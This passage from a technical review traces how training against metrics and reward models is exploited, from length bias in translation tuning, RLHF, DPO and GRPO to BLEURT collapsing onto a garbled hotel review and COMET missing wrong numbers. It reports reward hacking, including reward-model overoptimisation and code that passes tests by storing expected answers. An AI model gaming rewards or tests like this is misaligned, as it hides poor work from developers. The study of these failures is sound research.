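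The choice of tuning sentences could matter more than any of the fixes to BLEU+1. On the Arabic–English data with several references, PRO scored 47.60 BLEU after tuning on the least verbose half of the sentences and 50.79 after tuning on the most verbose half. The corresponding scores for MERT were 47.90 and 50.28.

Nakov and Vogel (2017), in *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, used this dependence to correct short outputs by discarding the shorter half of the tuning sentences. With one reference per sentence, the length ratio on the test set rose from 0.934 to 0.969 and BLEU from 28.88 to 29.51. Keeping all the sentences and adding the extra word to the brevity penalty gave almost the same result, with a ratio of 0.962 and a BLEU of 29.43. The longer half resembled the test set less than the full set did, so a better match in genre does not explain the gain. Nakov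 and Vogel also had to limit the difference in quality within pairs, because tuning on long sentences makes monsters more likely.

The length bias can vary with the tuning metric. Guzmán and colleagues note that tuning on TER, which counts edits, typically produces translations that are too short. Tuning on METEOR, which emphasises how much of the reference a translation covers, produces translations that are too long.

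### Raters' taste and the reward model

In translation, a length ratio of 1 means that the output is about the right length. Preference tuning has no reference to compare length against, and a longer answer may be more informative, so it is harder to tell whether growth in length is a fault.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied output length in RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has automatically generated preferences between conversational replies. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers from before and after RLHF by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards within each group.

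| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% estimate is somewhat fragile because few answers from before and after RLHF had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but the share from other changes was still only 15%.

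The last two rows suggest that raters' taste explains only part of this. Preferences in the data leaned mildly towards longer answers, but the reward models' scores rose strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs they predicted confidently, and the shorter one had won in most of their most confident mistakes. The reward models probably learned to favour length from a small part of the data, because it was an easy pattern, and then applied it everywhere.

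Balancing the training pairs by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked well on Stack, where answers after RLHF averaged 148 tokens and automated judges preferred them to answers from standard RLHF 57% of the time.

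Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Models trained on this length-only reward beat the pre-RLHF model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while those trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The length-only reward therefore did about as well as the learned ones, though the judges were other language models, which may favour long answers. Length alone was not enough. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

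### Length in DPO and its corrections

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dataset of conversations with an assistant, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the dataset of summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data.

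They traced the length bias to the score DPO implicitly gives each answer, β × log [P(y)/P₀(y)]. On answers from the preference data, this score had little or no correlation with length. On the model's own new answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the score's variance, so a check on the training pairs would have missed the bias.

Their remedy subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward in RLHF's objective and then repeats the derivation of DPO. The result is

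−log σ( β × log [P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β × log [P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)] + α × (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. With α = 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets, which cuts the initial push on the pair from 0.50β to 0.27β. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.73β. Training thus learns more from pairs in which the better answer won despite being shorter. Phrase-based translation systems had a similar term, a word penalty, but the tuning algorithm set its weight, whereas developers choose α by hand.

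A stronger KL penalty also shortened the answers, but models with a weak KL penalty and a length penalty did better at about the same length. Their win rates were nearly 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries than those of models with a strong KL penalty alone. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so comparisons at equal length are more informative.

Summing log-probabilities in a loss can create a length bias even when raters don't favor longer or shorter answers. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The totals are −200 and −100, so the preferred answer starts far lower in a loss that compares totals. If the rejected answer's total stays the same, training has to raise the preferred answer's average log-probability above −0.5 to reverse the order, which takes its typical token probability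 from 0.37 to above 0.61. This inflates the probability of long text whether or not its content is good.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) instead compares average log-probabilities per token, as beam search often does when it ranks hypotheses of different lengths. In the example, the two answers would then start with equal scores. DPO also gives them equal starting scores, because it subtracts the starting model's log-probability, which falls with length too. But this subtraction only partly corrects the length bias. On new data, the paper reports a correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability of 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

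Removing the division also made the answers worse, with long, repetitive passages. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge, the length-corrected win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. However, a lower correlation does not guarantee shorter answers. On this benchmark, SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's in one of four set-ups and longer in the other three, by up to 26%.

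*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened outputs by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

### Dividing by length in group-based training

Dividing by length can itself cause a bias if it changes how strongly training pushes on each answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same push, then divides it by the number of tokens in that answer. If two correct answers each start with a push of +1, each token gets +0.01 in a 100-token answer but only +0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. For wrong answers that start with −1, the pushes are −0.01 and −0.001. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

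Dividing by answer length can explain part of the growth in answers during reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is often taken as a sign that the model is learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division, along with another that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and called the result Dr. GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, this growth largely stopped and wrong answers were much shorter, while accuracy held up. Answers still grew while the reward was rising, so the division was not the only cause of longer reasoning.

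*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a related method based on supervised fine-tuning, in which training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. However, the length bias does not seem to explain differences in accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones and found the same performance trends after correcting for length bias.

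Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although it is not in PPO's published formula. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text comes in blocks of fixed length and the division only rescales the loss. Like the adjustment in BLEU+1, the division was convenient but became harmful when lengths began to vary.

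The same division can also make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that weights and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With only the loss changed, answers grew longer with GRPO and collapsed in length with GSPO. They attribute the collapse to GSPO's clipping, which removes many more tokens from the update than GRPO's does, and disproportionately those in wrong answers. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the division favours the short ones among them.

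LUSPO corrects this by multiplying each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Compared with GSPO, it raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition by up to 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter text model and 6.9 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. On a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the gain was only 0.5 points.

Answer length depended on the training questions as well as the loss. With GSPO, answers became much shorter when the model trained on a broad set of science questions with images, but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added competition mathematics, which needs longer reasoning. In that case, longer answers earned more reward because they were more likely to be correct.

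## Overfitting to the metric

A language model that writes longer answers because they earn higher rewards will usually earn higher rewards on new prompts too. Povey and Woodland saw a different failure in 2002, when unsmoothed MPE raised the training score but also raised the error rate on new speech. Testing on new recordings was enough to reveal that failure, but new data can't reveal a faulty score, because the score rises there as well. Developers then need a different measure, and the most reliable one, human judgement, is slow and expensive.

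### One system tuned to fourteen metrics

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, used MERT to tune the same Chinese–English system to 14 metrics, then scored each version with every metric on new text. Only the system's 14 feature weights differed between versions. The table shows some of the results. TER counts word edits, as WER does, but treats moving a block of words as a single edit. Higher scores are better for BLEU and METEOR, and lower scores for TER and WER.

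| Tuned to | BLEU | METEOR | TER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 43.29 | 76.75 | 66.78 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 44.68 | 84.74 | 71.49 |
| TER | 28.81 | 38.65 | 71.33 | 63.92 |
| WER | 29.88 | 39.76 | 71.85 | 63.82 |
| BLEU minus TER | 31.42 | 41.50 | 72.97 | 64.46 |

Each version tuned to a single metric does best on that metric. Switching the tuning target from BLEU to TER improves TER by more than five points but lowers BLEU by three.

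Cer and colleagues showed online workers pairs of translations of 200 sentences, each with a human reference, and asked which they preferred. One of the metrics used for tuning was TERp, an extension of TER that accepts synonyms and paraphrases. Earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. For Chinese, however, workers preferred the BLEU-tuned version to the TERp-tuned one 57.5% of the time. For Arabic, these two versions tied, but workers preferred the BLEU-tuned version 62% of the time to one tuned to a form of METEOR whose settings other researchers had chosen to match human rankings.

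A metric can therefore be better than BLEU for grading finished translations and still be a worse tuning target. One likely reason is that researchers measure agreement with people on translations from systems that were mostly tuned to something else, whereas tuning to a metric favors translations that it overrates. Another possible reason, suspected by Cer and colleagues, is that their system lacked the features to benefit from TER's more flexible treatment of word order. Tuning to TERp was also unstable. Over five runs, the BLEU score of the TERp-tuned system had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for the BLEU-tuned system.

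The last row of the table shows an early remedy, tuning to a combination of metrics. This lowered BLEU by 0.4 but kept most of the gain in TER. For Arabic, the combination scored slightly higher on BLEU than tuning to BLEU alone, at 46.36 against 46.05. The published human comparisons do not include the combinations, so these results show only that combining metrics gives good scores on more of them.

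### A BLEU gain that readers did not notice

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a direct test of whether sequence-level training improved translations for readers. Google's researchers trained English–French models to maximize likelihood until the models stopped improving, then refined them with reinforcement learning. BLEU is poorly suited to single sentences, so the reward was a related score based on sequences of one to four words. This score was the lower of two values: the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Adding a small likelihood term to the objective kept training stable.

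Raters fluent in both languages then scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Both neural systems in the table combine eight models.

| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | — | 4.82 |

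The move from phrase-based to neural translation raised BLEU by 3.35 and the human score by 0.59 points. At the same rate, the 0.81 BLEU gain from reinforcement learning should have raised the human score by about 0.14 points, but it fell by 0.02. The researchers suggested that the sample may have been too small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not have matched what raters valued. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Because of this doubt, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

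The English–German models also overfit in the ordinary sense. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data, but test BLEU went from 24.67 to 24.60.

Readers noticed the improvement when BLEU rose seven points in the Chinese–English experiment by Shen and colleagues, whose network had started out barely better than a phrase-based system. A large BLEU gain over a weak baseline probably includes real improvements, but a gain of less than one point over a strong baseline may not.

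### Learned metrics as training targets

Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET agree with human ratings better than BLEU does, which makes them attractive training targets. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned likelihood-trained translation models with minimum risk training, targeting a different metric each time. When they targeted BLEURT for English–German, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero.

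For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model replaced the translation with the same garbled German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

Yan and colleagues traced the review to the training corpus, which contains many hotel reviews and so makes such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT accepts them because its training examples came from similar text. BARTScore had a different weakness. It scores a text by its probability under a pretrained language model, and German–English models trained on it produced outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over, perhaps because repetition is easy to predict.

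Training on COMET did not cause this kind of collapse. It raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%. The fall in BLEU is hard to interpret, because the model may have switched to equally good wording that shares fewer words with the reference. Even training on BLEURT caused no collapse in translation into English.

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies for the English–German collapse. The first mixed in the likelihood loss, as speech researchers had done with frame smoothing. With 40 to 60% of the weight on minimum risk training, the learned metrics improved and the word-matching metrics stayed level. The second trained on BLEURT combined with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and a similar metric by about 14.5%.

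The entropy of how often each sentence occurred in the test translations measures the variety of the outputs. With BLEURT alone, it was 6.58 bits, the same as for about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, it was 11.55 bits, which matches the human translations and is the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

Combining metrics works if the metrics have different weaknesses. As Yan and colleagues point out, their method can't detect a fault that all the metrics share.

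### Wrong numbers and wrong names

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) found a fault in COMET that produces fluent, plausible mistakes, which are harder to spot in the output than an obvious collapse into hotel reviews.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding optimises the output for a metric without training the model on it. The system samples many translations of a sentence (100 in this study) and scores each one with the metric, using the other samples in place of references. It outputs the translation with the highest average score. Developers can therefore preview what training on a metric might encourage without having to train the model first.

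With COMET as the metric, one chosen translation gave 1980 as the year a musician left a band, although the source and most of the samples had 1970. Another misspelled the name of Algeria's president. The table shows how often the chosen translations between English and German contained a genuine error in a number.

| Metric used to choose | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (matches characters and words) | 4.6% |
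| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The 2021 version was worse even though its training data consisted of more detailed human ratings, based on the errors in each translation.

A separate test confirmed that COMET penalizes these errors too lightly. Amrhein and Sennrich took good translations, altered one item in each and scored them against human references. On average, changing a number lowered the COMET score by 0.07 and changing a name lowered it by 0.12, whereas replacing or misspelling an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.36.

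Ordinary beam search output had the fewest errors in numbers and names of any method tested. COMET's weakness at detecting these errors hardly affects its scores if most of the translations it evaluates have the right numbers. Choosing the best of 100 samples by COMET gives that weakness many more chances to affect the result, and so would training on COMET.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix this problem by retraining COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which they had corrupted numbers or names and lowered the ratings. The retrained metric was more accurate on numbers but still did worse than BLEU in both translation directions. They suspect that COMET's pretrained language model represents different numbers very similarly, and that later training has trouble undoing this.

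### Testing with a different metric

The standard advice to optimise one metric and test with another assumes that the two metrics do not make the same mistakes. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) checked this assumption with human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a learned metric to choose one. They compared this with greedy decoding, which takes the model's most likely word at each step.

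Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, according to raters who marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Checking with other metrics did not reveal the problem. The raters found that translations chosen with a version of Google's MetricX that needs no reference were worse than those from greedy decoding, but six other learned metrics scored them higher.

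The Chinese–English user reviews show one way this can happen. The table gives the raters' average error scores, where lower is better. The total also includes style and terminology errors.

| How the system chose | Total | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.28 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| Best by MetricX | 2.93 | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| Best average rank over several metrics | 2.06 | 0.34 | 1.35 |

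Translations chosen by MetricX read better but were less faithful to the source. In another Chinese example, a seller says an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. The translation with the best MetricX score said the item was out of stock. But the pattern varied with the type of text. On English–German social media posts, choosing by MetricX gave a slightly better total than greedy decoding.

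The system in the last row of the table used a mixture of learned and word-matching metrics. It ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and took the one with the best average rank. This method did best over all six language pairs, and its advantage over greedy decoding was statistically significant. Kovacs and colleagues think averaging helps because different metrics are biased towards different bad translations. Only one person rated each translation, and it remained unclear how to evaluate such systems automatically.

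Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the general problem "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when a system is graded with the same metric that shaped its output, or a related one. For example, in a public translation contest in 2024, one entry used COMET to choose its outputs and came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters.

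They also examined the effect sentence by sentence for English–Chinese. Choosing among 20 candidates with COMET raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, a gap that would normally mean people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. But the character-matching score chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and on about a third of the sentences, COMET and chrF disagreed about whether the translation had improved. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less. Neural metrics tend to have similar architectures and training data, so they can share mistakes.

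Interference was milder when a metric only selected the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 sentence pairs, drawn from a pool of 10 million either at random or by metric score. With data selected by the metric CometKiwi, the model improved on all nine metrics, with BLEU rising from 21.7 to 26.2, so the gain was probably real. But on each of the three metrics used for selection, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected by that metric, so the scores could not be used to determine which selection was best.

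To correct for this, Pombal and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had helped to choose. They then used the model to estimate the COMET scores the affected system would have received without interference. The table shows how well each method agreed with human rankings of the contest entries, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It includes only comparisons that involve the entry described above.

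| Method | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the interfering metric | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| Corrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Using another learned metric was no better than using the one that had chosen the translations. The correction did not help across the full set of systems, and it helped very little among strong systems, where it matters most. The other metrics that the correction relies on have some of the same bias.

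A metric from a different family, such as chrF, is less likely to share a learned metric's mistakes. But chrF penalises good paraphrases, so a drop in chrF is a reason to read the translations, not proof that they got worse. These findings are also relevant to the translation results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who used their main evaluation metric to select the preference pairs. Pombal and colleagues expected preference tuning to cause interference but did not test it.

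### The curve of reward over-optimisation

The translation studies mostly compare a system before and after optimisation, whereas *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also measures quality during optimisation. Tracking small changes in quality with human raters would take a very large number of judgements, so the study uses a "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a second reward model is trained on those labels, and a language model is optimised against the second model. The gold model then scores the language model's answers by the same standard that produced the labels.

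The optimisation was either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With both methods, the gold score eventually fell if optimisation went too far. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the second reward model and the amount of data it learned from. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

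| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

More than half of the maximum gain comes in the first unit of divergence. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). For any α and β, the gain falls to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

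A KL penalty can stop training near the peak only if developers know where the peak is. They cannot locate it from the reward they observe, which can keep rising after the gold score has begun to fall. The formula is less helpful for predicting how extra comparisons move the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect.

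The gold model is also an idealised stand-in for human judges. Both reward models are neural networks, and if they share mistakes, as translation metrics do, a language model could exploit those mistakes without lowering the gold score. Human ratings might then start to fall before the gold score does.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overfit to its limited set of comparisons in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests DPO and two related methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging quality. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting points. The formula above fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than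 the exact formula.

Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that DPO can over-optimise.

### Speech models in 2026

Recent work on speech shows how much the ranking metric can matter. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, trained a model that isolates one person's voice from a recording of two speakers. The model generated 16 versions for each recording. The team ranked them by three metrics and used the best and worst under each metric as a DPO pair.

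The first metric was DNSMOS, a learned measure of how good speech sounds. The second was the word error rate (WER) of the Whisper speech recogniser on the extracted speech. The third compared the extracted speech with a clean recording of the speaker, using the internal features of WavLM, a speech model. The table shows the results reported for each metric.

| Pairs ranked by | DNSMOS overall score | WER |
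|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.12 | 12.9% |
| DNSMOS | 3.26 | 16–17% |
| WER | 3.11 | 13.0% |
| WavLM similarity | 3.12 | 12.3% |

With DNSMOS ranking, the model learned to remove the short bursts of noise in consonants such as "t" and "s", which made the speech sound smoother but harder to understand. Longer training made the problem worse, with WER reaching 32% after the third pass under the strongest KL constraint. Some runs with weaker constraints went beyond overfitting to the metric and broke the model, with WER rising above 70% and the DNSMOS score collapsing too.

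Peng and colleagues conclude that WavLM similarity is hard to exploit in this way, which is plausible because the metric compares the output with a recording of the right words in the right voice. The evidence for an improvement is weaker. They tried 15 combinations of KL constraint and training length with each metric, and with WavLM only one combination clearly lowered WER below its starting value.

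*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) scored real recordings and synthetic speech with NISQA, a learned measure that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality. The base model, which had no preference training, scored 4.36, higher than the real recordings at 4.07. Training a system to maximise NISQA would therefore do little to make it sound more like the recordings.

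### Whether word error rate was safer

Speech recognition has no well-known equivalent of the hotel review, largely because of its metric, WER. WER is zero only if the output matches the reference transcript word for word, and every difference increases it. The 29-word review that BLEURT scored at 0.90 against the reference "a" would have a WER of 2,900%. A blank output has a WER of 100%, and a recogniser that ignores the recording can hardly do better than that.

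WER weights all words equally, so training could in principle sacrifice important words to get a larger number of trivial ones right. But a recogniser cannot lower its WER by adding mistakes, and the possible damage shrinks as WER approaches zero because fewer errors remain that could fall on important words. This holds only as far as the human transcripts are accurate, since a recogniser that matched them perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

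How safely a system can be tuned to WER depends on the task as well as the formula. When Cer and colleagues tuned a translation system to WER, its WER improved, but it lost about two BLEU points and more than three METEOR points. They concluded that tuning to edit-based metrics tended to give worse translations than tuning to BLEU. Closeness to a single reference is a much better guide to quality in speech recognition than in translation, because a recording has roughly one correct transcript while a sentence usually has many good translations.

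The voice-extraction study fits this explanation. Across all 15 settings, ranking pairs by WER never caused a collapse like the one with DNSMOS. WER stayed between 13% and 16%, and the DNSMOS score barely moved. But ranking by WER did not improve intelligibility, and WER is a poor measure of whether a voice sounds natural, which matters when the output is sound instead of text.

The automatic tests used to score language models on programming tasks usually check only some of what a program should do. A program can pass by storing the expected answers instead of computing them, whereas only one sequence of words matches a transcript. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence of success than matching a transcript, though the two measures can look equally objective.

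## What the measured gains consist of

Even when a metric is sound, one system may score higher than another only because training made it more reliable at things it could already do, or because of chance. Translation researchers studied both problems years before they arose in language model training.

### Sharpening in translation

Sharpening means concentrating probability on the words that a model already ranks highest. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) called this "peakiness" and argued that it might explain much of what reinforcement learning had achieved in translation. The paper studied REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that samples an output from the model, assigns it a reward, and raises its log-probability in proportion to that reward.

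Their simulation reduced translation to choosing one word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation network. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that the network initially ranked highest earned 1, and every other word earned 0. If the correct word started in second place, training moved it to first within 100,000 steps. If it started third or fourth, it did not reach first in that time. If it started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the length of real training. The simulation also made learning easier than it usually is, with a noise-free reward and a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one.

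REINFORCE is slow here because it learns only from the words it samples. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 0.001 and training samples one word at the same point in the same sentence 30 times. The chance of sampling the correct word at least once is about 3%. A mediocre word with a probability of 0.3 will come up about nine times, and each time its reward makes it more likely and the other words less likely.

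A positive reward can sharpen the distribution even if it is the same for every word. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and either word receives a reward of 1 when sampled. With a step size of 1, sampling the first word, which happens nine times in ten, raises its probability to about 0.92. Sampling the second lowers the first word's probability to about 0.60. The changes to the raw scores cancel on average, but most individual updates raise the probability of the word that was already more likely.

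Choshen and colleagues then tried a constant reward on a real German–English system. A reward based on BLEU raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73, and a reward of 1 for every output raised it to 30.72. With the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how widely probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. In about half the cases where the starting model did not rank the correct word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower, and the simulations predicted almost no progress from those ranks.

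Minimum risk training had similar limits in the simulations, although it sharpened the distribution only slightly. Adding the reference to the sample, as Shen and colleagues did, ensures that the sample contains a correct output. But it can push the model towards text very unlike anything it would produce, a problem bold updating had in phrase-based translation.

### When the reward carries new information

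Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, first repeated the experiment with a network already trained on the same data, a set of German–English talks. Policy gradient raised BLEU only from 33.49 to 33.84, while the average probability of the top word rose by 25%. A constant reward gave 33.53, practically no gain.

They then started from a network trained on a different dataset and adapted it to the talks. They gave the model BLEU scores for its own translations but not the references. The table gives test BLEU with a beam of 5.

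| Training on the talks | BLEU | Rise in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | — |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| Self-training on the model's own output | 20.35 | 99% |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 22.62 | 89% |
| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 27.08 | 104% |
| Likelihood training on the references | 29.38 | 25% |

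Sharpening cannot explain the gains in this experiment. Training with a constant reward sharpened the distribution most but produced no gain, and the largest gain came from likelihood training on the references, which sharpened it least.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the disagreement partly to the data. If a model has already trained on the references for the same sentences, a reward based on those references adds little, so an effect such as sharpening can account for much of the small gain. They also point to techniques that the earlier paper had left out of its main analysis. Subtracting the average reward makes worse-than-average translations less likely, and in their experiments it added almost two BLEU points. This is hard to reconcile with Choshen and colleagues' finding that subtracting a constant from the reward stopped their system from learning at all, which they took as a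 sign that the reward was not causing the improvement.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes improbable words more likely to be chosen, also moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks. But it did not improve BLEU in the new domain, where the score was 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2. Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that the model must be reasonably good before this training starts, because a random network would never sample a translation that earns a reward.

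### Reliability or new ability in language models

The same dispute arose in 2025 over reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Researchers usually investigate it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time before training, and afterwards solves five of them 80% of the time and the other five never. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

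Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found milder versions of this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored lower than its trained version with one attempt per problem but about 9 points higher with 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

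The starting models seem to have succeeded through valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the starting model solved. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised the whole pass@k curve. Like the references in the translation experiment, those answers contained information the model could not have sampled for itself.

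*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason much like Choshen and colleagues'. If none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the model learns least from the problems that most need a new approach.

Other experiments found wider coverage, and the starting point seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), when models had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened them. When applied directly to pretraining checkpoints, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results had the same pattern, with small gains on familiar data and much larger gains on new data.

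The task also matters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that use tools over several steps, and the trained model's lead grew as k increased. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in sixteen. This is weaker evidence because the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments often crossed only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

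On long tasks, reliability and ability become harder to tell apart. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising each step to 90% raises the success rate to 35%, which in practice is a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the related argument that training on solvable subtasks can build solutions absent from the starting model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which training sharpens what the starting model already does well but may also produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

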